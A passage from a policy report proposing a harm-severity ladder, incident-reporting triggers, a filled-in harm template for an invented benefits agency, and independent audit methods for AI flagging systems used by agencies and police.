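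| 5. Irreversible harm | A family loses its home | Someone dies or is permanently injured | A platform destroys the only copies of a family's photographs |

The time limits are judgement calls. Eight weeks seems a reasonable starting point for Level 4 because someone paid monthly would miss about two payments, but an agency that serves people without savings might choose four weeks.

Each person counts once, at the highest level they reached. Someone who got a letter, lost six weeks' money to a suspension and was then cleared counts at Level 3. The counts from step 3 still include the letter and the suspension separately. If staff can't decide between two levels, they should choose the higher one and mark it as estimated.

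Many people will disagree with some of these comparisons. For example, a search in the street and a month without a shop's account are both at Level 3, although they are very different harms. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) concede in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that any such scale makes unlike harms look comparable, and that the thresholds determine which harms get attention. The ladder should therefore be used only to decide when an incident report is due, not to calculate a total harm score by multiplying levels by the number of people, or to rank a police force against a platform.

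### Two triggers for an incident report

The first trigger is a single severe event. The organisation should report any Level 5 harm, whatever the final decision about the person. It should report a Level 4 harm only if the person is later cleared or the case is still open after 60 days. Without those conditions, police would have to file a report for every justified arrest, and the Met made about 1,500 arrests with live facial recognition between January and mid-October 2026. The time limit stops an organisation from avoiding a report by leaving the case open, though the choice of 60 days is a judgement.

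The first report could be due within 15 days of the organisation learning that the conditions are met. That is the AI Act's usual deadline for serious incidents, although these conditions would cover many events below the Act's threshold. One report can cover several people affected by the same fault. The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose would work well, with an added field for the date each person's restriction ended.

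The second trigger is an accumulation of minor events. Under the European Commission's rules for financial firms, small computer incidents count together as one major incident if at least two happen within six months, share an apparent root cause and have a large enough combined effect. Most firms must check for this every month. Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten AI incidents. They conclude that assessing incidents one by one misses harms that build up, and recommend setting tolerances in advance.

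For AI flags, the organisation could check each month how many people it had restricted and cleared in the previous six months. The ceilings below are judgements.

| Highest level reached by people later cleared | Report if the six-month total exceeds |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10,000 people |
| Level 2 | 1,000 people |
| Level 3 | 100 people |

One way to set a ceiling is to test it on known cases. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot suspended payments to 1,411 entitled claimants over about ten months, who had to gather evidence and wait for staff to read it. The pilot would almost certainly have exceeded the Level 3 ceiling before HMRC expanded the scheme. The Met's log for 2026 covers nine and a half months and lists about 1,050 alerts with no action. If these were all short stops at Level 2, the six-month total would be about 660, and the force would publish the count without filing an incident report.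 Several thousand one-day payment delays would not require a report either. An organisation that considers this too lenient should lower the Level 1 ceiling.

A small council might never restrict 100 people. The financial rules address this by using both a share of clients (10%) and an absolute number (100,000). A similar rule for flags could require a report when an organisation restricts at least 20 people and clears more than half of them.

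Organisations could also avoid the ceilings by dividing cases among many narrow causes, such as one for each type of name mismatch. All cases flagged by the same model or rule should therefore count together by default. Because the ceilings are separate, a programme could also stay just below all three, and the auditor should be able to request a report when this happens. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with two incidents that caused moderate harm in several categories but severe harm in none.

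Fixed ceilings may also miss a sudden deterioration in a programme that normally affects few people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), mentioned earlier, sets a precedent by requiring medical device manufacturers to compare the number of less serious incidents with an expected frequency that they set in advance.

The invented agency clears an average of 142 held claims a month. If these cases are independent, the monthly number will have a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 142). The agency could file a report whenever it clears more than 177 in a month, which is three standard deviations above the average and would rarely happen by chance. Real cases often come in clusters, so past monthly figures would give a better estimate of the variation. The agency should also keep the same baseline from year to year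 unless the auditor agrees to change it. Otherwise, a gradual increase would be treated as normal.

The same monthly check should include complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some harms become visible only when individual reports are combined, as they are in the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Ten complaints about late payments may look unrelated until someone sees that the same rule flagged all ten people.

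### The completed template

If the invented agency used wrongful denials as its endpoint, its whole annual report on harm could be one line:

> The model led to 30 wrongful denials, or 0.03% of claims scored.

The full template needs extra details, which are also invented. Each claim is worth £20 a day. The agency contacted each entitled claimant twice and asked for three documents. One family was evicted after a wrongful denial. Staff also checked the records of 1,000 random unflagged claims.

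| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flags covered | All flags raised in the year, followed until the cases closed | Known |
| Claims scored | 100,000 | Known |
| Flagged | 2,000 (2% of claims scored) | Known |
| Put on hold | 2,000 (2% of claims, 100% of flags) | Known |
| Cleared | 1,700 (1.7% of claims, 85% of flags) | Known |
| Denied | 300 (0.3% of claims, 15% of flags) | Known |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 30 (0.03% of claims, 1.5% of flags) | Known |
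| Cases still open | 0 | Known |
| Days without payment, cleared claims | Median 6, 90th percentile 28, longest 84 | Known |
| Days without payment, reversed denials | Median 90, 90th percentile 120, longest 120 | Known |
| Contacts with entitled claimants | 3,460 | Known |
| Documents demanded from them | 5,190 | Known |
| Money withheld from them | £462,000, later repaid | Known |
| Searches and force | Not applicable | – |
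| Other losses | One eviction; 1,100 people did not answer the question | Partly unknown |
| Highest level reached by entitled claimants | Level 2: 1,000; Level 3: 650; Level 4: 79; Level 5: 1 | Known, apart from unreported losses |
| Held and then cleared, by group | A: 0.85% of claims scored; B: 2.55% | Known |
| Reversed denials, by group | Withheld because one group has fewer than ten | Known to the auditor |
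| Blind recheck of 100 denials | 10 wrong (95% interval 5% to 18%) | Estimated |
| Check of 1,000 unflagged claims | 10 ineligible (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) | Estimated |
| Benefit of the flags | 270 ineligible claims stopped, saving £972,000 if each would have continued for 180 days | Estimated |
| Incident reports | One for the eviction, others for the Level 4 cases, and one for accumulation at Level 3 | Known |

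Nobody in the table stayed at Level 0 or 1, because the agency stopped payments to every flagged claimant before checking. A manager should probably reconsider that policy first. If flags arrived evenly through the year, the agency would exceed the Level 3 ceiling within about three months, and could change the policy long before the annual report.

The template includes the benefits of the flags as well as the burdens. About 13.5% of the flagged claims were ineligible, compared with roughly 1% of the unflagged ones, so the model is clearly better than random selection. It also misses many ineligible claims, about 980 among the 98,000 that were not flagged. The £972,000 figure depends heavily on the 180-day assumption, which the agency should state.

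Subtracting the £462,000 withheld from the £972,000 saved wouldn't give the programme's net benefit. The agency eventually repaid the £462,000, but repayment doesn't undo a missed rent payment, and the people who were harmed weren't the ones who benefited. A council or parliament can use the table to help decide whether the programme is worthwhile, but the table alone doesn't settle the question.

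### Who should audit the records

The auditor should be independent of the people who run the programme. A national audit office can audit a benefits agency, and an inspectorate or court-appointed monitor can audit a police force. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms in the EU to pay for independent audits, and those audits could include these records. Because the platform pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, so a regulator should be able to repeat part of the work.

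New York has unusually good evidence on why independence matters. In 2013, a federal court ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional and appointed a monitor. *Twenty Eighth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) compares several reviews of the same police stops from early 2025, which had no particular connection with AI.

| Reviewer | Share of stops judged unlawful |
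|---|---|
| Independent monitor | 14% |
| Police department's quality assurance section | 10% |
| Local commands inspecting their own stops | 8% |
| Officers' direct supervisors | 1% |

The share of stops found unlawful falls steadily as the reviewer gets closer to the officer. The CUNY ISLG study found a large gap between retired judges, who identified a lack of reasonable suspicion in 10% of reported stops, and supervisors, who did so in 1%. The NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026) gives 11% and 1% for unlawful stops in the first half of 2025. Some disagreement is reasonable, and the judges in the CUNY ISLG study reached no consensus on 7% of stops.

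### Finding interventions that staff did not record

Staff may leave a stop unreported because they are busy, they misunderstand the rules or the stop looks bad. Auditors need to start from another source, because the stop reports don't show which stops are missing. Denerstein's team watched 325 body-camera videos and identified 39 stops, 12 of which (31%) had no report. With so few stops, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 46%. Unreported stops by officers who never turned on their cameras would raise it further.

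A low rate of missing records can still mean many missing records. In the CUNY ISLG study, judges found an unreported stop in 3% of the encounters officers had labelled as low-level. Officers recorded about 200,000 such encounters in two months, which implies roughly 6,000 with an unreported stop. The auditor should therefore sample minor encounters as well as serious ones, and weight the results by how common each kind is. The NYPD Monitor's sample contains a fixed number of videos from each category, so an unweighted average would not represent all encounters.

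The judges found 71% of unreported stops constitutional, compared with 72% of reported ones. This suggests that concealment was not the main reason stops went unreported, and that simpler forms might help more than punishment.

For the invented agency, a sample audit could include these checks. The sample sizes are judgements.

1. Take 300 interrupted payments from the bank ledger and look for a case record that explains each one. If none is missing, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true share of missing records is below 1%.
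2. Follow 200 flags, including some that staff dropped, from the first alert to the last payment. Compare the dates and documents in the log with the letters and call records.
3. Give 100 denied and 100 cleared claims to reviewers who can't see the model's score or the first decision.
4. Contact 50 people, including some who never replied to the agency, and ask what happened to them.
5. Recalculate the published figures from the original log, and check that corrected versions are still available.

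For police, the auditor can use body-camera footage instead of the bank ledger. For a platform, the auditor can compare the case records with technical logs showing when posts lost visibility or accounts stopped working.

The sample must cover every unit. Amsterdam News (2026) reports that New York police failed to audit stops by one specialised team from 2023 to March 2026, in violation of court orders. Across all specialised units, 83% of stops in 2025 were lawful, compared with 94% for other officers. Leaving out such a unit could make the whole force look better than it is.

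Voigt and Camp's study suggests that software may eventually help auditors review far more footage. The software could pick out recordings in which officers seem to detain or search someone, and a human could then check whether a report exists. The auditor would also need to watch a random sample of the remaining recordings, because otherwise the audit would omit any stops the software missed.
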